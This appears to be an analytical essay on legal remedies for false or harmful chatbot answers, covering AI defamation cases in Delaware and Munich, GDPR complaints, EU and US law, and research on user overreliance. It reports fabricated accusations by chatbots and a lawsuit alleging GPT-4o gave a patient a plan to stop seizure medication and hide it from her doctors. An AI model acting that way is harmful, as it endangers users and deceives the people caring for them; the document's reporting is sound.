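In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck go ahead with a claim that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, had spread false accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck accuses Google of deliberately building bias against him into the model, an allegation he got from the chatbot itself. The allegation matters because it might prove actual malice, as Calvert (2026) notes in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. The judge called it "sensational" but declined to reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The chatbot's statement looks like weak evidence, because a model can make up an account of its own programming just as it can make up a court case, and another run might produce a denial.

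Unstable answers also make defamation hard to find and prove. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses a business in 2% of its answers. If 5,000 people ask about the business, about 100 will read the accusation, but an employee who asks 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it (0.98²⁰).

A German court has gone further than any of these American rulings. When people searched for two Munich publishers along with the word "scam", Google's AI Overviews falsely linked the publishers to dubious business practices. The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the claims, according to ASIS. The Regional Court of Munich then issued a temporary injunction against Google (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

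German courts had treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly responsible, because search engines help people find what others have written. The Munich court decided that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, since it combines material from several websites into new claims. None of the pages in the search results had made the accusations, so the publishers would have had nobody else to sue. Google argued that users know AI answers are unreliable and can check the links. The court replied that the overview made sense on its own and included no indication that it might be wrong.

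OpenAI's warnings helped it in Georgia, while Google's similar argument failed in Munich. The plaintiffs sought different remedies, which partly explains the different outcomes. Walters wanted damages, which required proof of fault, and the one known reader hadn't believed the claim. The publishers wanted Google to stop, which doesn't require proof of fault under German law. Google said it would appeal and described the errors as specific and narrow.

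### Wrong personal data and dangerous advice

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or delete errors. It can apply to a falsehood that damages nobody's reputation, such as a wrong date of birth. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but couldn't correct the date alone.

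In 2025 noyb filed another complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The story included correct details about his home town and family. ChatGPT stopped repeating it after OpenAI added web search, but noyb argued that the false data could still be inside the model. A chatbot's false claim is harder to correct than a newspaper article, which can be deleted, because the chatbot can produce the same claim again in different words.

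Other lawsuits concern physical harm. Bowen Wan's parents are suing OpenAI over her death, alleging that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Courts have not yet tested these allegations, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the advice caused the harm.

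New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and cover injuries, but not purely financial losses. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The rules exclude information itself, so courts may have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the software or just wrong information.

### The missing duty of accuracy

None of the main AI and platform laws in Europe requires a general chatbot to answer ordinary factual questions correctly or consistently. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, and those with the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act sets accuracy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that authorities use to decide who gets a benefit, but a chatbot that answers questions about the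 benefit isn't normally classed as high-risk.

Since August 2026, the Act has also had a transparency rule for AI-generated text published to inform the public, according to Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026). The rule concerns whether readers learn that AI wrote the text, not whether the text is true. Broadcasters have criticized the transparency rules, warning in EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) that a broad definition of "deepfake" would put AI labels on too much trustworthy material.

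The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and public health, and to pay for independent audits every year. It covers Google Search, so it could also apply to AI Overviews. A regulator could ask Google what it does about false election information, but one wrong answer about a polling date wouldn't break the law by itself.

American states have mostly limited the defenses companies can use. Utah doesn't let a company defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming its AI, and a California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Both would have ruled out Air Canada's argument, but neither requires a chatbot to be accurate. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT misled consumers and failed to protect children (IBTimes UK,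 *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, 2026). If consumer protection law turns out to cover ordinary factual errors, it could partly make up for the lack of an accuracy requirement.

Someone who gets a wrong answer about a public service currently has little legal protection. If a chatbot wrongly tells a carer that she doesn't qualify for Guardian's Allowance, she may lose money, but the answer defames nobody, contains no false personal data and causes no physical injury. She would also have to discover the error before she could seek redress.

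### Objections to a legal duty

American free-speech law is a serious obstacle to a general duty of accuracy. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected speech. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is still disputed. A federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did at that stage of a 2025 case about the companion service Character.AI. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold the companies responsible.

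Even without constitutional limits, a government that punished wrong answers would have to decide which answers were right. This is easy for a filing deadline but much harder for how voter identification rules affect turnout. Requiring companies to test their chatbots, publish the results and correct reported errors would avoid most of that problem, because no official would need to rule on disputed facts.

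Liability could also make chatbots less useful. Manic (2026) predicts in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that companies will respond with more cautious answers and stop naming businesses that their systems can't clearly identify. A small firm with a common name could disappear from AI answers without having done anything wrong. That would harm the firm, though leaving a business out seems better than calling it a scam. Smaller developers would also find it harder than Google to pay for lawyers and tests, so a duty that grows with the number of users would discourage new companies less than a uniform one.

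### Teaching users to check

Companies and consumer groups often tell people to check a chatbot's answers. Which? advises users to ask clear questions, look at the sources and get professional advice on medical, legal and major financial matters. This is sensible, but few people seem to check. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

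Warnings have mixed effects. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic questions and estimation tasks with advice from an LLM, and tested measures such as a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain text. These reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to follow the advice. The random expressions of doubt in the Copilot experiment had a similar drawback, because they put people off right answers as well as wrong ones.

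Practice with feedback looks more promising. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to tell the reliable model from the unreliable one only if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. A training course could imitate this by having people check a chatbot's answers on subjects where the facts are easy to look up. But those participants judged the same model within a single session, and a course would have to change what people do weeks later, when nobody tells them which answers were wrong.
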